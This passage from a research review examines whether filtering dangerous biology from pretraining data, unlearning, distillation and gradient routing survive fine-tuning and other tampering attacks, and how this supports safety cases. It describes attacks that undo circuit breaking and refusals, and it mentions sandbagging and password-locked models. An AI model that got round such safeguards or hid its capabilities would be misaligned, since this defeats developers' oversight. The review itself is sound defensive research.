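Neither filter noticeably harmed general ability. Both filtered models scored near chance when the answer options were hidden, but nine or ten points above chance when the options were shown, which is too large a difference to explain by luck.

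Some of that excess could be knowledge that got past the filter, but much of it probably comes from the format. Questions that only two of the three test models had guessed blind stayed in the test. On the 405 that all three had guessed, the strongly filtered model scored 49% and the weakly filtered one 57%. A model with little of the relevant knowledge can evidently do about twice as well as chance on such questions.

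The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter removed practice at multiple-choice tests along with the biology. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the term list flagged. Both models gained about two points and the gap between them stayed the same, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap.

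The version with hidden options is better evidence of ignorance, but its scores span a narrow range. A model trained on all the dangerous biology scored only 11 points above chance, so a model with a third of that knowledge might score only about four points above chance. The range is narrow partly because these models are weak for their size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had far more training, scores 46% on the same questions.

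### Ten thousand steps on biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used papers obtained from the makers of WMDP, who had used some of them to write its questions, so the material was close to ideal for an attacker. They ran the attack four times on each model, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens each time.

The filtered models withstood this better than unfiltered models with circuit breaking, either alone or combined with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations while training it to behave well. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. This figure compares safeguards and does not mean that the filtered models stayed at chance throughout.

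O'Brien and colleagues' attack ran for ten times as many steps as Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR, but it used only two and a half times as many passages, because each step used 16 passages instead of 64. O'Brien and colleagues say they made their attacks as strong as they could, but they report only one learning rate for the long runs. In a side experiment, a gradual warm-up made the attack slightly more successful. A wide search over settings, like the one Hossain and colleagues ran, might have found an attack that taught the filtered models more.

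The attack with Wikipedia articles is better evidence for an inability argument, because the articles could hardly have taught the tested biology and the filtered models' scores didn't change. Che and colleagues had used harmless biology papers to restore lost knowledge in unlearned models. Trying the same attack on the filtered models would have been a closer comparison, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't do so.

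### Where filtering did worse

The attack on activations raised the filtered models' scores when the test showed the answer options. In that setting, circuit breaking with latent adversarial training resisted the attack better than filtering did. Circuit breaking alone was also more resistant than filtering to prompts containing worked examples.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to both attacks. It also made the model worse at using dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, which filtering alone can't prevent. Combining the two is sensible for safety, but it makes a low score harder to interpret, because the model might lack the knowledge or might only be suppressing it. A developer who wants to show that the model lacks the knowledge should also attack the filtered model before adding circuit breaking.

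O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers in two versions. One changed names, numbers and technical terms so that a layperson wouldn't notice, and the other filled the text with irrelevant school-level cell biology. They then mixed these documents into the data for the annealing phase of strongly filtered models.

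The false documents slightly slowed learning during fine-tuning attacks when the test showed the answer options. They didn't help on the other tests, and often raised the biology score. False statements shouldn't teach a model true facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the questions. If so, some of the improvement that real biology papers produce during an attack may not come from learning the answers.

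### Adding suppression to filtering

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the removed documents as examples of what the model should not learn. They trained models with up to about one billion weights and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier first removed the most medical documents, which held 20% of the tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that changed the weights to make the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. This added about 2% to the computation.

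An attacker then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted unseen PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model did. With DETER, the largest model needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the 0.10 million it needed with filtering alone. That was still only about 51 training steps, compared with two or three. In the smallest model, which had 113 million weights, DETER only tripled the number of tokens needed.

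These figures measure how quickly a model learns to predict medical papers, which isn't the same as learning medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also measured the error on the correct answers to medical questions. Before the attack, this error was 1.37 higher for a filtered model with 521 million weights than for the unfiltered model. When the filtered model had caught up at predicting PubMed papers, the gap was 1.54, so it had learned to predict the papers without getting any better at the questions.

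DETER's extra resistance is also weak evidence that its model has less medical knowledge. Before the attack, the largest filtered model's error on PubMed text was 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, so it gave the correct next token about 1.2 times less probability on average (e^0.21). With DETER, the gap was 8.04, or about 3,100 times less probability. A model that had never been trained on medical text would have a gap much closer to the filtered model's. DETER seems to have trained the model to avoid medical text, and the attacker has to undo that first.

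However, attacks don't remove all of the suppression at once. On medical questions, the two largest DETER models still scored lower than the filtered ones after a much longer attack, of up to 16 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether this is because the DETER models hold less medical knowledge or because they organize it differently. A developer could reasonably use DETER to slow attackers down, but should base the claim that the knowledge is absent on the filtering.

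By the end of that attack, token-level filtering, a gentler method, had caught up with DETER on the medical questions. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual words and phrases from a document and keep the rest. Glarou and Jaggi's version replaces each medical token with a placeholder and doesn't train the model to predict the placeholder.

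### Copying into a fresh network

A developer who has already trained on the dangerous material might still get something close to a filtered model. Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning, then used distillation, which meant training a new network from random weights to copy the unlearned model's predictions. The new network learns only from those predictions, so it has no access to knowledge that remains in the old model's weights but doesn't appear in its predictions. The copies relearned Korean or multiplication much more slowly than the unlearned originals, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

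The copy learns any unwanted knowledge that remains in the predictions it is trained on. One unlearned model still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had dropped to 62%. Its copy was less resistant to relearning than the copy of a model that scored 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

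θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old model to replace. With α at 0 the model is unchanged, and with α and β both at 1 the developer starts afresh. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Those figures come from the small language and arithmetic experiments, although Lee and colleagues report that the method also made unlearning more durable on WMDP.

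### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but keeps it in a part of the network that the developer can delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced this idea, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) developed it into a method called SGTM. The developer reserves a small share of the weights in every layer. Text labelled as dangerous can change only the reserved weights, while text labelled as safe trains the model with those weights switched off. Text without a clear label trains the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

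SGTM's main attraction is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish. When even a few Spanish stories went unlabelled, filtering became much less effective, while SGTM's effectiveness fell more slowly. Measurements during training suggest a reason for this. Unlabelled Spanish text still mostly changed the reserved weights, presumably because those weights already handled Spanish. The measurements provide evidence about where a capability is located in a model without requiring an attack on the model, which is rare.

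They then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. An attacker needed 92 million tokens after SGTM to bring the model's predictions of biology text back to the level of an ordinary model, compared with 85 to 92 million after filtering and 13 million after the unlearning method RMU. So SGTM was about as durable as filtering but used roughly 6% more computation.

The filtering figure is about 700 times the 0.12 million tokens that Glarou and Jaggi found for a model of similar size. The choice of target probably explains much of the difference. Shilov and colleagues' ordinary model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, so the attacker had to match a model that knew that kind of text well. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so an attacker who trained on PubMed papers could quickly match it on PubMed papers. A developer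 therefore can't apply a token count from one study to another.

Moving knowledge after pretraining is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tests this on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, called experts. The method aims to move dangerous biology knowledge into new experts and then deletes them. Restricting which weights the dangerous text could change, as SGTM does, left the model at 68.4% on WMDP after the deletion, because the original experts already held the knowledge. Even the full method relied on a final cleanup step to remove 30.5 to 36.6 points of WMDP-Bio performance. A claim that the knowledge is absent would then depend on that cleanup, and changes to a finished model have a poor record.

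### Larger models

O'Brien and colleagues tested models with 6.9 billion weights, which appear to be the largest language models in any published controlled test of whether filtering pretraining data withstands tampering. They noted in August 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but that none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

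Smaller studies give some reason for optimism. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. Shilov and colleagues found that less knowledge leaked out of the reserved weights as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

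But larger models also learn more from each document, so the few documents that slip past a filter could matter more. Larger models may also be better at working out a missing fact from related science. A developer of a much larger model would have to test for both effects, ideally by training an unfiltered version for comparison. Nobody trained an unfiltered version of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Its developers left certain viral genomes out of the training data, and further training on those genomes improved some of its risky abilities, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that we don't know how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

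### Facts and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. In 2025, two teams, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues (not the WMDP team), trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models that had seen the harmful text. Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

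O'Brien and colleagues followed this up with two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-weight models, one unfiltered and one filtered. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests and answers for about 1,200 steps, then tested them on 250 new requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable when the prompt contained examples of harmful answers.

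They propose that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily reconstruct it. Insulting someone or agreeing to a request takes only ordinary vocabulary and an ability to follow instructions, and a few examples are enough to show the model what the user wants.

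This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and the two sets of experiments used different models, filters and tests. To check it properly, researchers could remove both kinds of text from the same model and attack both gaps in the same way. The split between facts and everything else is also inexact, since multiplication is a skill, yet Lee and colleagues' models were slow to learn it if they had never seen it. Resistance seems to depend on whether a model can assemble the ability from the text that remains.

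The claim that resistance to tampering shows that a model lacks circuitry for "harmful behaviors" is too broad. A developer who has filtered out a branch of virology and tested the resulting model can argue that it lacks detailed knowledge of that branch. This evidence doesn't show that the model would refuse to help with a weapon, only that its help would lack detailed facts. Models probably learn abilities such as persuasion and planning from almost every kind of text, so a developer may have no particular set of documents to remove.

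## What a model without the knowledge can still help with

A developer who filters the pretraining data can show, at best, that a model lacks certain knowledge. An inability argument requires the stronger claim that the model can't help someone cause harm. A model without that knowledge may still be useful to an attacker if another source supplies the missing facts, or if the attacker needs help that doesn't depend on them.

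### The same questions with the answer supplied

O'Brien and colleagues tested the simplest way to supply missing facts, putting them in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 WMDP biology papers. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models then answered the questions both without the abstract ("closed-book") and with it ("open-book").

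The filtered model scored close to chance closed-book but almost matched the unfiltered model open-book, when both could consult a passage on the subject. Filtering had removed facts about the subject without much reducing the model's ability to read about it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained because a model may do best when it can combine the passage with its own knowledge.

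Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted giving the right answer even when the abstract contained it. But no model in the study withstood a staged attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstract. This is probably because fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking, as it had in the Wikipedia experiment, and the abstract supplied the facts that filtering had kept out.

Testers who fine-tune a filtered model and then ask only closed-book questions could therefore pass a model that would answer correctly if a user gave it the right paper. In a press release from the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. That is too strong, because the filtered models' biology scores rose somewhat during the long fine-tuning attack, and the models could use a passage without any further training.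 It would be more accurate to say that the model's weights lack the knowledge, and to list the documents and tools that users could connect to the model.

A developer could also train a filtered model to refuse questions on the subject, whether or not the user supplies a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 1.8 billion weights to refuse medical questions. A model trained on data with individual medical tokens removed refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. A model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. O'Brien and colleagues filtered whole documents, so refusal training might work poorly on their models. Fine-tuning would probably remove the refusals anyway.

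### Whether a search engine would do as well

O'Brien and colleagues respond to their own result in a footnote. They argue that if an attacker can give the model a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model is likely to add little.

The open-book experiment shows that a filtered model can read a passage about dangerous biology, but not that it reads better than its user. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who has the abstract, so the model only saves a person time in answering them.

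The reply is weaker when the right passage is hard to find or understand. A novice may not know which paper to look for, understand it, or notice that two papers disagree. A model that knows general science well could help with all of this without holding the dangerous facts in its weights. To measure that help, researchers would need questions that non-experts still get wrong with the papers in front of them. They could then compare non-experts who have only the papers with non-experts who also have a filtered model.

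Nobody seems to have run that comparison. The nearest evidence comes from a trial with leading commercial models, which wasn't designed to test filtering.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones.

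The main measure was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Measure | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, participants who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The top row compares four people with five, so it shows no meaningful difference between the groups. It is also weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

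They therefore pooled all five tasks in a later analysis and estimated that participants with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as those without, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of that group completed the step. Hong and colleagues chose these two analyses after the trial or describe them as exploratory, so they deserve less weight than the main measure, but they point to a modest benefit.

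This gives the search-engine reply some support. Even leading models added only modest help for people who could already search the web, and filtering dangerous biology more thoroughly from their training data would presumably not have made them more useful. But the evidence covers only novices using mid-2025 models. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because nobody had built special software around the models. Many participants also used the models lightly, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image.

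The benefit was clearest in growing cells, an ordinary technique with many harmless uses, where participants with models succeeded about six days sooner. In the more specialised task of assembling DNA, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and the final step was the only one of the 22 where the internet group did better. If that pattern holds generally, much of a model's practical help could come from knowledge that a narrow filter leaves in place.

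A broad filter might remove some of that help too. O'Brien and colleagues blocked 6,178 terms, and a random sample of them includes the names of a standard liquid for growing cells and two common laboratory enzymes, so their strong filter must have dropped some routine methods. Removing all such text would make the model a worse assistant for biologists.

### What question tests miss

A high score on a biology test can overstate the danger. Hong and colleagues chose models that had done well on biology tests, including some on which leading models had outperformed experts. They suggest that novices gained less than those results would suggest because experts wrote the test questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. Laboratory work also involves skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups in the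 trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A trained biologist might gain more from the same model, so the trial doesn't set an upper limit on how much a model could help more skilled attackers.

A low score on WMDP-Bio can understate the danger of a filtered model. The model could still be good at interpreting a photograph of a failed experiment, planning weeks of work or using other software.

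A developer also can't infer from a filtered model's failure on easy tasks that it would fail at everything harder. Filtering can produce a model that fails simple factual questions about a virus but solves much harder problems in chemistry, statistics or programming. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest ways in which a system could enable harm, because a system that can't enable those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This is reasonable for a model that is weak in general, since a model that fails easy tasks usually fails hard ones too, but filtering deliberately breaks that connection.

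Goemans and colleagues ask developers to justify their choice of proxy tasks with expert advice or experiments that establish a baseline. For a filtered model, a good set of proxy tasks would include questions that come with the relevant papers and practical problems that don't depend on the missing facts. If the model does well on these, the developer can still claim that the model lacks the knowledge but has much less reason to claim that it can't help.

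A laboratory trial tests the final claim more directly, because it measures what a model adds for someone who already has the internet. One group could have the internet alone, a second could also have an unfiltered model, and a third could have the internet and a filtered version of that model. Comparing their results could show how much danger the filtering removes. The trial would have to be large if few people complete the whole task. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10% requires about 430 people per group, or nearly 1,300 in total. A trial that measured progress at each step would probably need fewer people, since many participants complete the early steps even when almost nobody completes them all.

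### Tools that supply the missing knowledge

In the open-book test, the researchers chose the passage. A model connected to a search engine can look for passages itself, and many developers now sell models as agents that search the web and carry out tasks. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues in which such agents often behaved unsafely once they had retrieval tools. The open-book test was easier than real searching in one respect, because the passage always contained the answer and nothing misleading. A filtered model might be worse than an unfiltered model at telling reliable papers from bad ones, since it has less background knowledge to check them against.

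Other software can supply skills as well as facts. In the trial, the models' errors in DNA sequences held participants back. Hong and colleagues say that Biomni Lab, a newer system with specialised training in genetic data and laboratory protocols, makes significantly fewer such errors. A general model wouldn't need that knowledge itself if it could pass the problem to such a system and explain the result to the user.

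Fine-tuning the general model wouldn't reveal this danger, because the capability is in the other system. A tampering result therefore applies to only one component. To make a claim about the whole product, the developer has to test the model with the tools users will have, and retest it when those tools change.

### Working the knowledge out

A sufficiently capable model might not need an outside source, because it could work out the missing knowledge from general science. This is easier for some kinds of facts than others. Textbook principles are often enough to work out why a procedure failed or which of two methods is more likely to succeed. But the result of a particular experiment can be almost as arbitrary as a stranger's birthday, which no amount of reasoning would reveal.

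The best evidence on how the effect of filtering changes with model size comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and filtered medical text out of the training data. They measured how much training computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one does. At the largest size, the unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth as much computation as the model with token-level filtering, and about one-thirtieth as much as the model with whole documents removed. Both gaps grew with model size, so the larger models weren't making up for the missing text by inference.

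The filtered models also answered questions poorly. The largest ones scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One answer to a question from a member of the public began by saying that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

This is encouraging for filtering, but it is weak evidence about models that can reason well. A model with 1.8 billion weights and modest training can't work out much in any subject. O'Brien and colleagues' larger models saw some instruction-following examples late in pretraining but had no separate instruction training afterwards, and they were tested on single answers, not long chains of reasoning. Nobody seems to have removed a subject from the training data of a strong reasoning model and then given it time to reconstruct what was missing. Until someone does, a developer can't safely assume that the trend in small models holds for large ones.

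Rathi and Radford's results also give reason for caution about larger models. When filtered, these started further behind their unfiltered counterparts, but they needed less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to the computation used to pretrain them. A filter may also miss text that matters. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, learned basic French from stray phrases in them. They add that some text improves a capability without containing any knowledge of the subject, so a filter based on subject will not remove it.

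A developer could look for reconstruction by sorting the test questions, before running them, into those whose answers follow from general principles and those whose answers have to be looked up. If extra reasoning time raises the filtered model's score only on the first group, the model is probably working out the answers. A rise on the second group would suggest that the facts got past the filter or that the questions contain clues.

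### Skills shared with ordinary work

Filtering is most likely to work on a narrow body of facts that few documents contain and few users need. It is much harder to filter out the ability to break into computer systems, because most of that ability is ordinary programming skill. An engineer who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it both need to understand how the program fails.

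Rathi and Radford wanted their models to lose medical knowledge and keep biology, but the more medicine they filtered out, the worse the models became at biology. Removing single tokens harmed biology less than removing whole documents did, but still harmed it. For hacking, the neighbouring subject would be software development, which is among the main reasons people pay for language models.

Missing facts also matter less in hacking, because an attacker looking for a flaw in a program can usually put its code in the prompt. The model can often run its attempt, see the error and try again within seconds, whereas a novice can lose several days to a failed cell culture.

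Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattacks therefore relies on testing what the system can do rather than on removing knowledge. The tests use hacking puzzles as stand-ins for the real task, to assess whether the system could raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding or exploiting flaws in, for example, critical national infrastructure. Testers can't design puzzles for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues would have the developer watch for those after release and revise the safety case when one appears. A developer can make this argument only while the model is too weak to pass the tests. Once it programs well enough to pass them, there is no obvious way to remove the ability by filtering without also making the model a bad programmer.

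## Using the evidence when the developer keeps the weights

When a developer keeps the weights and serves the model itself, outsiders can change only the input, through the text they type, the files they attach and the tools they connect. The developer's testers can also change the weights and activations. If the model still fails at the harmful task after testers have fine-tuned it, outsiders should do no better with prompts alone. Tampering is therefore a conservative test of a closed-weight model, because it gives testers more control over the model than outsiders should have.

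Engineers reason the same way when they test a bridge with more weight than they expect it to carry. If a bridge meant for 40 tonnes holds 60, the extra 20 tonnes is a margin that covers errors in their traffic estimate. For a language model, the margin covers prompts that the testers never thought of. Developers need this margin because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, even classifiers that screen a model's input are unlikely to stop every attack.

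If a model regains a dangerous capability after fine-tuning, people who can only write prompts may still never be able to elicit it. The developer can't claim that the model lacks the capability, but may still be able to argue that its other safeguards are enough.

### Where the comparison with a bridge fails

A bridge that holds 60 tonnes must also hold 40, because both loads lie on one scale. Fine-tuning isn't just a heavier kind of prompt. In principle it's true that tampering can do whatever prompting does, since a prompt affects an answer only by changing the activations, and a tester can change those directly. But testers try a handful of attacks out of a vast number, and a prompt might succeed where all of those fail. The developer is really relying on an empirical claim:

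best score that outsiders get by prompting ≤ best score that testers get by tampering

Fine-tuning drew out at least as much capability as prompting in 64 of the 65 models that Che and colleagues attacked. But in Niyigaba and colleagues' password-locked models, putting five examples in the prompt drew out more than fine-tuning did. Testers can reduce the risk of underestimating a model by trying their best prompts on both the original and the tampered version and using the highest score.

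A safeguard that obstructs fine-tuning is a more awkward case, because it could let the model pass the harsher test without preventing users from drawing out the capability with prompts. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary chat with TAR's first public version revealed some of its biology knowledge. For a closed-weight model, that result matters more than how long TAR resisted fine-tuning.

The choice of attack also differs from the open-weight case. Users of a closed-weight model can't train it, so the developer needs to find out what knowledge the model already contains rather than how quickly it could learn. The most useful attacks recover hidden knowledge without teaching the model much, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, or fine-tuning on half of a set of independent facts and testing on the other half. Longer attacks are still worth running, but the developer should compare the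 results with those from a model that was never trained on the dangerous material.

| Result of the attack | What the developer can claim while users can't train the model |
|---|---|
| Both models stay near chance | Inability, if the same attack works on models known to hide the knowledge |
| Both models improve at the same rate | Still inability, because the attack probably taught the subject |
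| The developer's model improves much sooner | Not inability: the model probably held the knowledge already |

### What has to hold outside the model

Clymer and colleagues want developers to justify their assumptions about the deployment before arguing about the model's behaviour. These assumptions include that the weights are secure from human actors and that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service. An argument from tampering depends on both, as well as on assumptions about tools and later changes.

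Someone who steals the weights can do anything that a user of an open-weight model can do. The developer's test results are still useful after a theft, because a long attack that failed gives some idea of how much work the thief would need to do. But the developer can no longer dismiss an improvement because the attack taught the model the subject, since the thief can teach it too. The safety case should therefore include evidence of good security along with the test results.

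A developer that lets customers fine-tune its model can refuse training data about dangerous biology, limit how long the model trains, and test the result before the customer uses it. Screening the data works much better for a filtered model than for one whose knowledge has been suppressed. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, training on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, a suppression method, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. No screen for dangerous text would catch those articles. A developer that relies on suppression would therefore have to test every customer's model or offer no fine-tuning.

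The developer decides which search tools to connect but can't stop users from pasting papers into the prompt, so the safety case should cover both search results and pasted papers.

The developer also has to reopen the case when the model or the available attacks change. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* calls for new evaluations when a model is notably more capable on automated tests in risky subjects (equivalent to at least four times the effective computing power) or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods have accumulated. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition compared with Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic ran only voluntary automated tests.

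The six-month rule suits tampering evidence well, since a model that withstands today's attacks may not withstand those developed six months later. When the developer relies on filtering, any new unfiltered training data should also reopen the case, even if the capability-based trigger hasn't been met. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training and still raised the filtered models' biology scores somewhat. An update of that size could restore some of the missing knowledge without making the model noticeably better at anything else.

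Goemans and colleagues ask for two written procedures: one for revising the safety case when the threats change, and one for taking the system offline quickly if the case seems to be failing. They acknowledge that these might not work, because harm could come faster than anyone can respond and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Still, a developer that holds the weights is able to take the system offline.

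An inability claim may not last long. In its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, Google warned that revisions "in the next few months" could reach its critical level for helping novices cause harm.

### Giving trusted users the missing knowledge

Filtering takes knowledge away from legitimate researchers as well as attackers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a closed-weight developer could give it back to trusted users by letting the model consult a database of dual-use knowledge only when working for them.

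In such a system, the developer might train a filtered model and keep documents on the sensitive subject in a separate database. When a verified biologist asked a question, software would find the relevant passages and add them to the prompt. Everyone else would get the same model without the database. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book experiment suggests that this would work for simple questions, but it might work less well for problems that require broad knowledge of the subject.

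Circuit breaking makes a model worse at using dangerous facts in the prompt, so a developer using this arrangement would have to leave it out of the version for trusted users. The developer would also have to keep those users' conversations out of later training data, or the model could learn what the filter had removed. Restricting access to the database only limits what the developer supplies, so an untrusted user who already has the right paper doesn't need the database.

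Anthropic has pursued the same goal in a different way. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that requests to the Fable 5 model about virology, toxicology or molecular design go to a weaker model, Opus 5, and that the company plans to offer trusted users fuller access. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a verification programme for organisations whose biological research triggers the safeguards on the newer Opus 5.5, and a similar one for cybersecurity professionals.

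In Anthropic's system, the strong model has the capability and safeguards control who may use it, so an attacker who gets a request past the safeguards can use the capability. When a filtered model is paired with a separate database, the model doesn't hold the facts in the database, so an attacker can't extract them from the model with a prompt. The attacker would have to get into the database, for example with a stolen account. Controlling access to a database is a familiar security problem, and developers probably understand it better than how to make a language model refuse reliably.

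### Whether this is an inability argument

Researchers disagree about what to call an argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge and the developer keeps the weights. O'Brien and colleagues describe their work as progress towards inability-based safety cases for closed-weight models. Clymer and colleagues define an inability argument as one that must hold even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction. They compare inability to a robber who doesn't steal a diamond because he is an infant, and control to one who doesn't because he is in jail.

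Clymer and colleagues classify both unlearning and data filtering as control arguments. In their version, the developer erases facts about weapons or filters them out of the training data, then keeps checking whether the system has relearned them. If it has, the developer resets its memory or repeats the erasure. This works only if the developer has possession of the system, and Clymer and colleagues list secure weights as a prerequisite of any control argument.

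They also consider the evidence moderate at best, because an AI system could get around many restrictions without knowing any specific facts, for instance by persuading people to help it. But they expect the approach to keep working for very capable systems, since some plans require specific facts however clever the planner is. By contrast, they think ordinary capability tests can provide strong evidence that a weak model is harmless, but stop helping once models become useful enough to do much of people's work.

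Goemans and colleagues define inability as a system being unable to do something "even absent any safeguards", which leaves open whether a filtered model qualifies. It does if filtering is just part of how the developer made the model. But if filtering is itself a safeguard, as the full title of O'Brien and colleagues' paper calls it, the model without safeguards is the unfiltered one, which has the biology knowledge.

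Clymer and colleagues' distinction isn't exact either. A system in use might learn dangerous things over time, and one of their remedies, even within an inability argument, is to keep monitoring its capabilities, which they note requires secure weights. Some of their inability arguments would therefore fail if the developer published the weights.

The choice of term matters most when a developer uses an inability claim to decide how much security it needs. Clymer and colleagues discuss a commitment by Anthropic to protect its weights in specific ways if its systems become able to survive and replicate on the internet. In their summary of the reasoning, a system is probably safe if either it can't replicate, or its weights are secure and the developer monitors it well. Applied to biology, the same reasoning would let a developer relax its security once it had shown that its model lacked the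 dangerous capability. But the argument is circular if the developer showed this only by assuming that nobody can take the weights.

Calling the argument "control" avoids this mistake because it makes the need for security explicit. But the label also covers both a model that lacks the knowledge and one that has it behind an output filter, and a jailbreak can extract the knowledge only from the second. The best solution is probably to write the condition into the claim: "the model lacks this knowledge, and it can't help with this task as long as outsiders can't train it or supply what is missing". A reviewer can then check the two halves separately, whichever label the developer prefers.

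### How developers estimate the most a model can do

Developers publish their capability tests in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. The biology section of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers trials of how much the model helps people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, probing by experts, long virology tasks, questions about bioweapons and attempts to evade DNA order screening. Based on these tests, Anthropic could not rule out significant help from Opus 4.

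A model that refuses to take part in such tests looks less capable than it is. One remedy is to test a "helpful-only" variant, which has reduced safety training and seldom refuses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes testing such a variant in a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model.

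Another remedy is to look for refusals in the test records. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier card, quotes Anthropic as saying that it took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, some from partly trained versions of the model, and used an automated grader to look for refusals and sandbagging. Mowshowitz objects that this relies on a model admitting in its visible reasoning that it is holding back, which he expects to stop working just when it matters most.

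A helpful-only variant shows what the model does when it doesn't refuse, but it doesn't rule out a capability that stays hidden for some other reason. Taylor and colleagues found that training their sandbagging models not to refuse didn't reveal any new capability, but training them on a correct demonstration did, so fine-tuning on the task itself is the stronger test. Anthropic's six-month rule treats fine-tuning as a way to bring out capabilities, which is different from citing a model's failure after fine-tuning as evidence that it is safe.

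Anthropic doesn't cite tamper resistance as a reason for any of its conclusions about biology in these cards. Tamper resistance would be of little use for the less demanding threshold, because the company already assumes that its strongest models can help. Anthropic also doesn't say that it deliberately kept those models from learning dangerous biology. Its Transparency Hub lists "deduplication and classification" among the methods it used to clean and filter the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5. That description doesn't show whether the filter removed any dangerous biology, so an outsider can't start by assuming that hidden knowledge is unlikely, as they could with a well-filtered model.

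### Claude Opus 5.5 and its two thresholds

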